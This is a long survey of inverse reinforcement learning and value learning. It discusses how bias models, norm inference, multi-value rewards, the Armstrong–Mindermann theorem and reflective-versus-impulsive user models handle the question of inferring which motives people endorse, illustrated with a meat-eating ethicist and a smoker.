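The observer treated the donor's inconsistency as random. People also make systematic errors, and a modeller who knows the pattern can write it into the planner. Hyperbolic discounting is one well-studied pattern. It has the same form as the earlier formula for delayed francs, so a reward d days away has 1/(1 + k·d) of its full value. With k at 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

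Procrastination shows how much assumptions about the way people choose can affect the values inferred from their behaviour. Suppose a writer has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 on whichever day she does it, and the finished paper later brings her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational writer would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting only adds to the penalty. This writer waits until the ninth day. In a simulation, a model that assumed rational choice plus random error assigned a very high probability, after six idle days, to R being below 1, meaning that the paper was not worth the work to her. When she finished it on the last day, the model attributed the delay to heavy noise, and its final estimate of R was not much above its initial one. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting,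 never assigned a high probability to R being below 1.

An invented example shows why the second observer hesitates. Let k be 1 and R be 2.5, let the effort of the work count as −1, and let the reward arrive the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. Working tomorrow looks better every day until the last one, when her only alternative is not to write the paper at all. She therefore puts the paper off for eight days, even though she values it at two and a half times the effort of writing it.

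In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) applied the idea to a choice much like the ethicist's. In their simulated town, a character walks to lunch at a vegetarian cafe or a donut store. Each place gives an immediate utility and a delayed one, so donuts can be tempting at close range even if the cafe is better overall. A "naive" character takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. A "sophisticated" character foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

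The observer in this model uses Bayes' rule to infer several unknowns at once, including the character's utilities, beliefs, discount rate and noise. In one example, the character had donuts for two lunches and went to the vegetarian cafe for a third. The observer put the probability that the character preferred the cafe at 0.59. An observer who left out discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat one of the lunches as noise. Similarly, a character who ate burgers at seven of ten dinners could still prefer lentils. But 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it rose when Evans and colleagues gave heavy noise a lower prior probability, so it depends quite a lot on their starting assumptions.

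Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the two walks, after showing them earlier lunches that suggested a liking for the vegetarian cafe. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is good evidence that the model resembles the way people interpret each other's behaviour, though those interpretations might be wrong.

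A correction helps only if the modeller corrects for the right bias. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated agents who were still learning their way around a small grid, where any of 25 reward functions could be the true one. An observer who assumed their behaviour was settled gave the true function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing, even after watching 181 journeys. Observers who allowed for learning did much better, mostly even when they were wrong about the details of how the agents learned. In some cases, changes in behaviour revealed more about the reward function than settled behaviour would have. What the ethicist orders the day after a burger might be similarly informative, and a model that treats her ten dinners as interchangeable would lose that information.

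Another theoretical limit is that IRL generally cannot learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's reward to identify the best policy for that person, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

### Can moral failure be a bias?

Some moral failures would fit a discounting model. If the ethicist ordered lentils whenever she chose a day ahead, and burgers when she chose at the counter, her choices would show the same reversal as the choice between $100 and $110, and an observer could reasonably attribute the burgers to temptation. The approach can also account for false beliefs. Evans and colleagues consider a character who heads for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. Someone who buys beef from a farm they wrongly believe to be humane has made a similar mistake, and an observer who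 knows about the belief can allow for it.

Nothing in Schwitzgebel's story suggests that the ethicist would choose differently a day ahead, though. If she would order next Tuesday's burger today, there is no reversal to correct, and the discounting model returns a preference for burgers. To treat the burgers as a lapse, the modeller would have to assume a planner biased against acting on her moral views, and decide beforehand which of her choices express those views. The lentils could equally be the lapse, if she had stopped believing that meat is wrong and ordered them out of leftover guilt.

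Distance from temptation also has no special connection with morality. A man might calmly plan a tax fraud for months and then, with the form in front of him, give in to a sudden urge to be honest. The same planner that would let us infer that the ethicist prefers lentils would classify this man's honesty as an error.

### Is there a rational agent beneath the biases?

Economists have debated this kind of correction under the name of preference purification, which means working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and using those reconstructed preferences to measure the person's welfare. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's psychology in some detail but simply assume that the agent inside is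 rational and has settled preferences. In bias-corrected IRL, the planner corresponds to the shell and the reward function to the inner agent.

Infante and colleagues give examples of choices in which nobody can say what the inner agent wants. In one experiment they cite, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Psychologists can explain the gap, since people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but that doesn't show whether the first price is too low or the second too high. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. More of them picked something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of day seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar next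 week, but that doesn't make the apple the correct choice.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Consumers facing complicated energy tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest supplier for exactly the same electricity, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. Price gives an objective ranking of the suppliers, but there is no such ranking for mugs and snacks. Infante and colleagues also mention a small child whose parent limits their chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child wants something that really is pleasant, and the wish is not a mistake. The same is true of the ethicist's wish for a burger.

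Unlike the students, who had no verdict on the correct price of a mug, she has stated a verdict against the burger, so the observer doesn't have to infer her standard by correcting her dinner choices for bias. But judgements depend on context too. Infante and colleagues point out that people assessing their satisfaction with life give too much weight to whatever is on their mind. An ethicist who has just spent a morning on a lecture about slaughterhouses may overestimate how much she cares about them, much as hungry workers overestimate how much they will want a Mars bar next week.

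Daniel Hausman had defended preference purification, and in *On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) he questions three criticisms he finds in the critique: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He also distinguishes his view of welfare economics from that of the behavioural economists being criticised. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach, but argue that his answer still relies on an inner rational agent.

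A later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, proposes a way to purify preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying preferences only means making them coherent. This seems a good answer to the charge that purification rests on bad psychology, but it helps less when an observer must choose between $3.12 and $7.12, because a student who settled on either price in both situations would be coherent. The ethicist could likewise become coherent by giving up either burgers or her verdict.

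This matters mainly when a system acts on the inferred preferences for the person's benefit, and little for prediction. Thoma (2020), who is sympathetic to the critique, counts humility about other people's interests among the attractions of orthodox welfare economics. Overriding a person's seven burger choices because of a fitted discount rate gives up some of that humility, and needs a better justification than the model's fit to the person's behaviour.

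### Moral rules in place of rewards

Arnold and colleagues propose that a system should represent moral norms as explicit rules. They argue that people judge an action by the intentions, reasons and norms behind it, and by what the person would have done in other circumstances. A reward function fitted to behaviour, they say, represents none of these. Someone who calls a nurse for a patient in pain may be following the same norm as someone who rushes over to hold the patient's hand.

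They also prove that no reward function of the usual kind can capture certain norms. The proof uses three states, like rooms in a row. A person in the middle room must go on to the third room if they came from the first, and back to the first if they came from the third. A standard reward function depends only on where the person is, what they do and where they end up. For any such function, some best policy always takes the same exit from the middle room, which breaks the norms half the time. Choosing an exit at random does no better.

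In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested a more realistic case. A robot should care for a patient if the patient's last signal gave consent, and stop if it withdrew consent. At each step the patient gave each signal with a probability of 10%, so most of the time the robot had to remember the last one. The IRL system could see the current signal but had no record of earlier ones. In each of 500 trials, the system learned from a robot that followed the norm, but the system itself then did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of the steps.

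The obvious fix is to add the patient's last signal to the system's inputs, after which ordinary IRL should work. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, but reply that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past will matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. Their reply is reasonable for a robot that must learn unfamiliar norms, but the experiment is about memory more than morality. A robot that sorted parcels according to the last instruction it received would fail for the same reason. Moral norms probably raise this problem more often than tastes do, because promises, debts and consent all depend on the past, but a distaste for having the same dinner twice in a row raises it too.

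Kasenberg and colleagues' alternative, norm inference, searches for a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". It measures how badly behaviour violates a rule by counting, roughly, the time steps one would have to delete for the remaining behaviour to obey it. Rules score better if they are short and if the observed behaviour violates them much less than random behaviour would. In principle the search could find the consent norm, but Kasenberg and colleagues do not report that it did, and they say that finding a rule this complex would take a long time.

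The ethicist's dinners show a different weakness in norm inference, which would be more likely to attribute to her a principle against eating lentils than the one she teaches, against eating burgers. A diner who chose at random would break the rule "never eat a burger" at five dinners in ten. The ethicist broke it at seven, so the rule fits her choices worse than it fits random ones. "Never eat lentils" fits her choices better because she broke it only three times.

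Norm inference can also find rules where there are none. In 50 trials on a small grid, Kasenberg and colleagues had an agent pursue random rewards, inferred norms from its movements, and then had a second agent follow those norms. In many cases the second agent earned nearly as much reward as the first. They regard this as a strength because a system can learn from behaviour by treating it as rule-governed, whether or not it actually is. But a rule can therefore fit a person's behaviour without being one they hold, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer what that person believes is right.

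Arnold and colleagues' fuller proposal avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't rely on behaviour alone. People could teach the system norms in ordinary language, and the system would then pursue reward only in ways that satisfy the norms as far as possible. In their illustration, an agent on a three-by-three grid walks past the nearer of two goals because a norm forbids it. The ethicist could state her rule about meat. An assistant built this way would then never order her a burger, so it would apply her moral judgement to her meals more strictly than she ever has.

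### A separate reward for each value

Two papers from February 2026 keep rewards but split them up. Both start from a list of values and give each value its own reward function, which represents what the value means in a particular setting. A person's overall reward is a weighted sum,

R(s, a) = w₁·R₁(s, a) + w₂·R₂(s, a) + …

where the weights show how much each value counts for that person. In an example from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value that matters more to them.

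The method has two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of action sequences on one value at a time and rate how much better one is, and a neural network learns a reward that reproduces their ratings. In the second, IRL estimates the weight a person gives each value from their behaviour. The algorithm guesses the weights, predicts how often someone with those weights would take each action in each state, compares these frequencies with the person's own, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

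The researchers tested both stages on simulated people. The firefighters balanced professionalism (good practice with the right equipment) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The drivers balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency as they crossed a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments. The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly, estimating 0.401 and 0.601 for a firefighter whose actual weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

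The simulated drivers' motives were as hard to identify as the donor's. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method estimated 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency, but it still reproduced the driver's routes perfectly and predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. On these roads, fast segments also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who cares about emissions make much the same choices. Naming the values in advance did not help the method tell them apart, because the data lacked the variation needed to separate them. The tests also made the task easier by giving the algorithm each simulated person's complete policy rather than a limited sample of trips.

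Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to groups. Their algorithm collects judgements from each simulated person about which of two action sequences is better on each value and which the person prefers overall. From these judgements it learns one shared meaning for each value, clusters people who give the values similar weights, and trains a policy for each cluster. It starts with a fixed set of judgements. As the policies improve, it repeatedly collects comparisons of new behaviour from randomly chosen people, moves each person to the cluster that best predicts their preferences, and updates the weights and rewards.

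Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on 15 firefighters with five sets of weights, and on 28 users of a simulated car with 14 sets of weights on safety, comfort and reaching the destination. They compared it with their own earlier clustering method, which uses no further questions, and with PbMORL, which does not cluster people itself.

| Method | Firefighters: overall preferences | Firefighters: meaning of values | Car: overall preferences | Car: meaning of values |
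|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier clustering method | 91.5% | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| New method | 96.8% | 95.9% | 90.8% | 83.9% |

The percentages show how often each method agreed with people's answers about pairs it had not trained on. The new method did best throughout, most clearly in learning what the values mean. It described the car users with only four to six clusters, which is reasonable because their 14 sets of weights were rather similar. The cluster policies came close to the best available ones, but fewer than half of the firefighter policies were exactly optimal.

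These papers give moral content a more distinct place than standard IRL does. The ethicist could say that lentils are better for animals and, separately, that she would rather have the burger, and the model would keep both answers. But the values on the list need not be moral, and the methods treat comfort the same way as safety. Both methods assume that people choose rationally by their weights. In the first paper, other needs and goals matter only when the values leave a tie, so its method would have to list the taste of beef as a value or ignore it. Either way, if she chose the burger at seven of ten dinners, the method would give the animals a low weight.

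Neither paper represents reflection. The weights describe how much each value counts in a person's choices or stated preferences, and no second set describes how much the person thinks it should count. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues remark that asking people for feedback during learning "fosters self-reflection", citing earlier work on inferring values. But their simulated people cannot reflect, because they answer every question from fixed weights. If a real person changed her mind halfway through the questions, the algorithm would treat her earlier and later answers as evidence about the same weights.

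## Can behaviour alone show which motives a person endorses?

A modeller could add a second set of weights for how much a person thinks each of their motives should count, but would need evidence to fit those weights. Suppose a long-term smoker would go on smoking even if an effective treatment for his addiction were available, perhaps because he expects to relapse whatever happens. One theory is that he values smoking, and another is that he is addicted and does not value it. Both predict that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow and turn down the treatment, and a modeller can specify both theories so that they predict the same behaviour in every hypothetical situation. Yet an assistant might offer him a cigarette when he seems low if he values smoking, but should never do so if he doesn't.

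Most mistakes in IRL are easier to detect. Someone may do a dull task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model that infers she enjoys the task will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100, but it would fail if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because she would take it. No such test can distinguish the two theories about the smoker if they agree about everything he would do.

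One reply is that preferences a person doesn't endorse are not a separate category. On this view, the smoker's behaviour shows that he prefers to smoke, and he is mistaken when he believes that he prefers not to. People invent the category because they dislike what they find in themselves, and an observer need only record the preference and the mistaken belief about it.

This reply describes some people well. A man who says he loves opera but is relieved whenever a performance is cancelled is probably wrong about what he likes, and might admit it if a friend pointed it out. But an unhappy smoker will probably agree that he prefers smoking, because that is what bothers him. His wish to stop is a second-order desire, like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and evidence about what he prefers can't refute it. The reply also doesn't settle whether the assistant should serve his preference or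 his wish.

The reply is more persuasive about a smoker who is in denial about the health risks. He has no wish to stop, so anyone who says he doesn't value smoking must mean that he wouldn't value it if he faced the facts. That may be right, but it is a view about what counts as a person's values, and observing his behaviour could not confirm it.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this problem. In their setup, the observer knows how the environment works and knows the person's entire policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R that satisfy p(R) = π.

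They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the given policy. So even a complete record of the smoker's actual and hypothetical behaviour is compatible with the theory that he wants only to grow tulips and is extremely bad at pursuing that goal.

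Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three splits that fit any policy and are of no use to anyone. They define a reward function from the policy itself,

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a is what the person does in situation s, and 0 otherwise

and a "greedy" planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. They then reverse a planner by feeding it the negative of the reward, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R).

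| Reading | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | greedy | R_π | He wants to do exactly what he does, lapses included |
| Indifferent | outputs π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing, and smokes anyway |
| Reversed | greedy, reversed | −R_π | He does whatever he least wants to do |

The reversed reading works because the two minus signs cancel, as they do for any sensible account of a person. If a planner with the usual human biases and a reward function for health, company and nicotine explain the smoker's behaviour, the reversed planner and the negated reward function explain it equally well. A system that maximised the negated reward function would seek out whatever he most wants to avoid.

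Opposite motives can also explain the same act in less contrived cases. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

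Scientists can accept rival theories that make identical predictions, but the choice between rival accounts of a person's preferences matters as soon as an AI system starts to maximise them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. An engineer would get the same answers from either theory. For preferences, a comment under the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee but might rather not need it. A system could treat the coffee as a mistake and help the person cut down. With a different model of human error, it could decide that the person is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since they would be happy and want more once they had tried it.

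### Why simpler explanations do not help

People usually choose between theories with the same predictions by preferring the simpler one. That would rule out the angels, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't rule out the useless readings. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Applying a planner to a reward function that fits with it produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three useless pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 to whatever π does", so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A sensible pair and its reversal differ by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite either.

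Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes those choices but doesn't show which part of them is bias. People's judgements about that vary between cultures and individuals, and even the order of the questions can change how someone assesses their own values. The conjecture seems plausible, though the problem of the reversed pair would remain even if it were false.

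Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still as simple as before, because its planner only has to run the policy. Penalising complexity in the planner alone, or in the reward function alone, fails because each useless pair has one half that is trivially simple. Requiring the halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the rational pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

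A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS submission objected that its argument relied on a constant that might be very large. The reviewer still thought the central claim probably held, and raised the paper's score after they replied. The published proof is different but also limited, because it applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations like reversing a planner take little code. An eccentric language could give the sensible pair of planner and reward function the shortest description. This exception is minor, because whoever designed the language would already have to know which pair was sensible.

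### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes nothing about how people turn their wants into actions. An observer who makes an assumption about this, such as softmax choice, can rule out most reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a person's reward or as rational behaviour, and an observer can't learn them from behaviour alone. They also point out that people judge each other's wants and errors all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. This is reason for optimism about smokers, but less so about the ethicist, since people who agree about cigarettes may still disagree about whether guilt over a burger is conscience or a hang-up.

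The theorem also applies to what the smoker says, because speaking is an action. If he says "I wish I could stop", that sentence is part of his policy and fits any reward function under some planner. An observer who trusts it has to assume that he is sincere, and that what he says about his smoking has more authority than the smoking itself. Both assumptions are reasonable for most smokers.

Choices about one's own future motives are better evidence of what a person endorses than most other choices are. If the ethicist would take a pill to remove her taste for beef, an observer has good reason to think that she doesn't endorse that taste. But a man might buy nicotine patches only to placate his wife, so to conclude that he doesn't endorse his craving, the observer has to assume that buying them expresses what he wants better than his smoking does. The smoker who turns down treatment doesn't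 provide even this evidence.

The theorem also covers only what an observer can see from outside. Alice might run a program that calculates her odds from the cards and calls when she will probably win, or one that studies Bob's manner and calls when she will probably lose. Anyone who could read the program would know whether she wanted to win or lose. Armstrong and Mindermann add that reading the program reveals her motive only if its labels mean what they seem to mean, and nobody has such labels for a human brain.

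### A moral value or a moral pressure

Suppose an observer has solved every measurement problem in the ethicist's case and knows that the burger's lead of 0.85 is a liking worth 2 minus a moral objection worth 1.15. The observer can still divide these numbers between reward and planner in several ways.

| Reading | Reward for burger minus lentils | Added by the planner | Burgers predicted | Dinner with the higher reward |
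|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and morality are both values | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | burger |
| Guilt is a pressure | 2 | −1.15 | 70% | burger |
| Appetite is a pressure | −1.15 | 2 | 70% | lentils |

Observing her in new situations doesn't help tell the three readings apart. If the cafeteria switched to lab-grown beef and her objection disappeared, all three would predict burgers at 88% of dinners. The donor's motives were easier to separate because a new letter could change one without changing the other. Here the observer already knows how strong both motives are, but not which one she would want an assistant to serve.

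The first two readings lead to the same dinner recommendation but to different treatment of her guilt. An assistant that helped her get over the guilt would do her a favour if it is only a pressure, but would weaken something she cares about if it expresses a value. Each reading fits some people. The second fits a man who feels guilty about working on Sundays though he sees nothing wrong with it, and the third fits an unwilling addict.

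Manipulation produces the same ambiguity. Suppose propaganda or a drug gives a person a new goal, which they then pursue efficiently. An observer can say that the person's reward function has changed, or that it is the same but something has overridden it. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's notation can express either. Most people would choose the second account for a drug, but would find the choice harder for a strict upbringing, which also changes what people feel bad about without their consent.

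### Ambiguity that more data can reduce

Behaviour can reveal some uncertainty about moral motives. Imagine two perfectly rational diners. One is sure that the harm behind each burger has a moral weight of 1, while the other thinks the weight is equally likely to be 0 or 2. They order the same meals, but a convincing argument would change only the second diner's orders, so an assistant that knew of such an argument should treat the two differently. If both are free to look for arguments, only the second has a reason to, so their behaviour will eventually differ.

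In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculated how much ambiguity about the reward function remains once an observer has assumed a planner. They studied three common planners, which were perfect optimisation, softmax choice, and one that gives up some reward to keep its choices more random. For all three, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if a system uses the reward function in the environment where the system learned it, but they found no such guarantee for a new environment.

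A man hands in every wallet he finds at work, always in front of colleagues. A reward for honesty and a reward for admiration both fit his behaviour. A system that confuses the two will do no harm in that office, but it could go wrong in an empty car park. Watching him in both places would help, and earlier work that Skalse and Abate cite shows that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity. The normative assumption is that his choices, apart from some noise, are the best ones by his own values. That may be a fair assumption about this man, but it is what is in dispute for the ethicist.

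The assumed planner also has to be accurate. Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose someone exercises on half the days when they could, the effort has a disutility of 1, and the benefit arrives 30 days later. Under softmax choice, the discounted benefit must equal the disutility. The benefit before discounting must therefore be about 1.35 if each day's delay reduces its value by 1%, or about 4.66 if each day's delay reduces it by 5%.

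These are worst-case results, so typical errors may be smaller. But no model of human choice will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously and combining it with other kinds of data. The guarantees that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for people who are still learning also depend on a normative assumption, that practice brings people closer to what they want. A smoker who gets better at finding places to smoke would formally satisfy this assumption.

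### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Models of social media users instead allow for systematic conflict within a person. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

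In their model, a user scrolls through a series of posts. An impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to each post, and with probability p it moves straight on to the next. Otherwise a reflective self, "system 2", decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants to continue with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of doing something else. The expected number of posts per visit and the expected utility to the reflective self are

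posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts that the reflective self wants. The second covers the posts that the user scrolls through afterwards because the impulsive self won't stop. With v at 3 and W at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Posts per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
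| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third, although users get four times as much utility from the second. If it keeps making its content harder to stop using, visits lengthen until the user's utility reaches zero. Beyond that point the reflective self chooses not to visit, so the user quits abruptly just when visits are longest.

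Additional evidence can distinguish the rows. In the third, users would say in a survey that they had wanted to see two posts but had seen four, which is enough to work out p. Behaviour can help too, because in this model the reflective self decides whether to visit. If fewer people visit but they stay longer, this suggests that the content is hard to stop viewing rather than valuable. It suggests the same if many users leave as soon as they see a reminder to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's beliefs about how a feature affects users, which the data alone can't provide.

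They state their normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. The same visits could also fit a person who actually prefers silly videos and whose reflective self is too strict. Their assumption is probably the better one for chips and scrolling, since many users regret the time they spend. But the reflective self in their model is only far-sighted and need not be moral. A man who sets aside an hour to torment strangers online, and stops when the hour is up, has no conflict between impulse and plan for the model to detect.

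### Return visits as evidence of value

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for value in when users come back. Their idea is that a worthwhile visit keeps drawing a person back for a long time, while the pull of a merely tempting one soon fades. They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of visits at time t is

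λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where μ is a base rate and the sum runs over earlier visits, at times t′. The sizes of the impulsive pull, α₁, and the reflective pull, α₂, depend on what the user saw on that visit. The impulsive pull fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂. In most of their simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time about 2% of the impulsive pull remains and 37% of the reflective pull.

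Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind determines both pulls uniquely, because only one combination of a fast-fading and a slow-fading curve produces a given pattern of returns. The proof requires the curves to fade at different speeds, and the platform to show sufficiently varied content and choose it independently of when the user visited before. Real platforms may well break the last condition, since they adapt their feeds to what users do.

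In tests with simulated users, recommendations based on the estimated reflective pull achieved the highest possible utility, while recommendations based on both pulls together achieved about half of it when the two were mildly opposed. When the pulls faded at the same speed, the method could not tell them apart. The experiment on fading speeds used about a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would reduce the time needed but assumes that similar behaviour reflects similar values.

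The mathematics separates a slow pull from a fast one, but it is a normative assumption that the slow pull reflects what the user values. A smoker who has come back to cigarettes for decades is a clear counterexample. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model and accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They cite evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful, and they expect the method to point in the right direction on average.

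A model that treats lasting motives as values and brief ones as impulses could easily misjudge conscience. A documentary about slaughterhouses might stop an ethicist from eating beef for two days, while the memory of a good burger keeps her buying more for weeks. The model would classify her moral response as the impulse and the burger as what she values.

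## How have value-learning proposals represented moral reflection?

A value learner must take the ethicist's considered verdict into account if it is to treat her conscience as more than an impulse. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Stuart Armstrong, who proved the theorem about planners and rewards with Mindermann, starts from people's existing preferences about their own preferences. Others would have a system learn how people like to deliberate, predict what a wiser version of them would want, or trace the reasons that connect one value to another. A more recent proposal is to have the system aim for what a good assistant would do instead of what a person prefers.

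### Morality as a label

In *“Moral” as a preference label*, Armstrong says a liking for Abba or avocado should not rank as high as human rights, but he doesn't want programmers to build the difference in. People label some of their preferences "moral" and have a meta-preference that preferences with this label should count for more. A system that learned both the labels and the meta-preference would give moral preferences extra weight, and how much would vary from person to person. Armstrong adds that the result shouldn't change much if a borderline preference, such as a wish that everyone knew their own history, gains or loses the label.

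His method for combining preferences appears in an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. The system lists statements that a person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon", and gives each value v a weight w(v) between 0 and 100. Each value also endorses or opposes particular rewards, on a scale θ from −1 to 1. The weight on a reward R is then

weight(R) = max(0, Σ w(v)·θ(v, R))

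The total can't fall below zero because "I don't want to care about my weight" is different from "I want to be fat". The first can cancel a wish to be slim but shouldn't create the opposite wish. Similarly, if the man who feels guilty about working on Sundays has guilt with a weight of 30 and a wish to be rid of it with a weight of 50, the sum is −20, which the formula raises to zero. An assistant would stop keeping his Sundays free, but it wouldn't look for work to fill them.

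Values can also endorse or oppose other values, and this is where meta-preferences come in. The system puts all the values in some order and adjusts each one according to those before it:

adjusted w(v) = max(0, w(v) + Σ adjusted w(v′)·θ(v′, v))

It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Suppose the ethicist's love of burgers has a weight of 60 and her concern for animals a weight of 40. She also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 20, that her moral preferences should count for more. The meta-preference's endorsement is 1 for her concern for animals and −0.5 for her love of burgers.

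| | Love of burgers | Concern for animals | Lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the meta-preference | 60 | 40 | burger |
| Meta-preference always counted first | 50 | 60 | lentils |
| Average over all orders | 55 | 50 | burger |

The meta-preference comes before any other given value in only half of the orders, so averaging over them halves its effect, which in this example changes what she has for lunch. Armstrong averages because values can endorse each other in a loop, and a loop has no natural starting point. He tells readers who dislike mathematics that they can skip this step because it contains no real insight. When Kaj Sotala commented that the post gave too few reasons for its formal choices, Armstrong replied that not all of them had deep philosophical justifications.

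He defends such choices by aiming for a synthesis that is adequate rather than elegant. It must avoid outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and it must give strong values a strong influence unless the person's other values firmly oppose them. By that standard, both lunches are acceptable, and arbitrary steps matter only when the weights are close. This defence is fair for most decisions but less convincing for the ethicist, who doesn't regard the wrongness of eating meat as a close call, and whose verdict is only added to her other preferences with a moderate weight of 20.

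### Reflection that hasn't happened yet

A person may have no view on a question until someone raises it. Armstrong's example is liposuction. A person may come to oppose it if someone introduces it with "lazy people can cheat by...", but approve if the description starts with "efficient people can optimise by...". His system would therefore predict what the person would think in many possible futures and average the results, counting only futures in which the person considers the question and the system doesn't push them towards an answer. He suggests discounting later views by a thousandth per day, so an opinion held a year from now would have about 69% of the influence of one held today. He leaves open how to define a future free of undue influence, and says the definition is vitally important.

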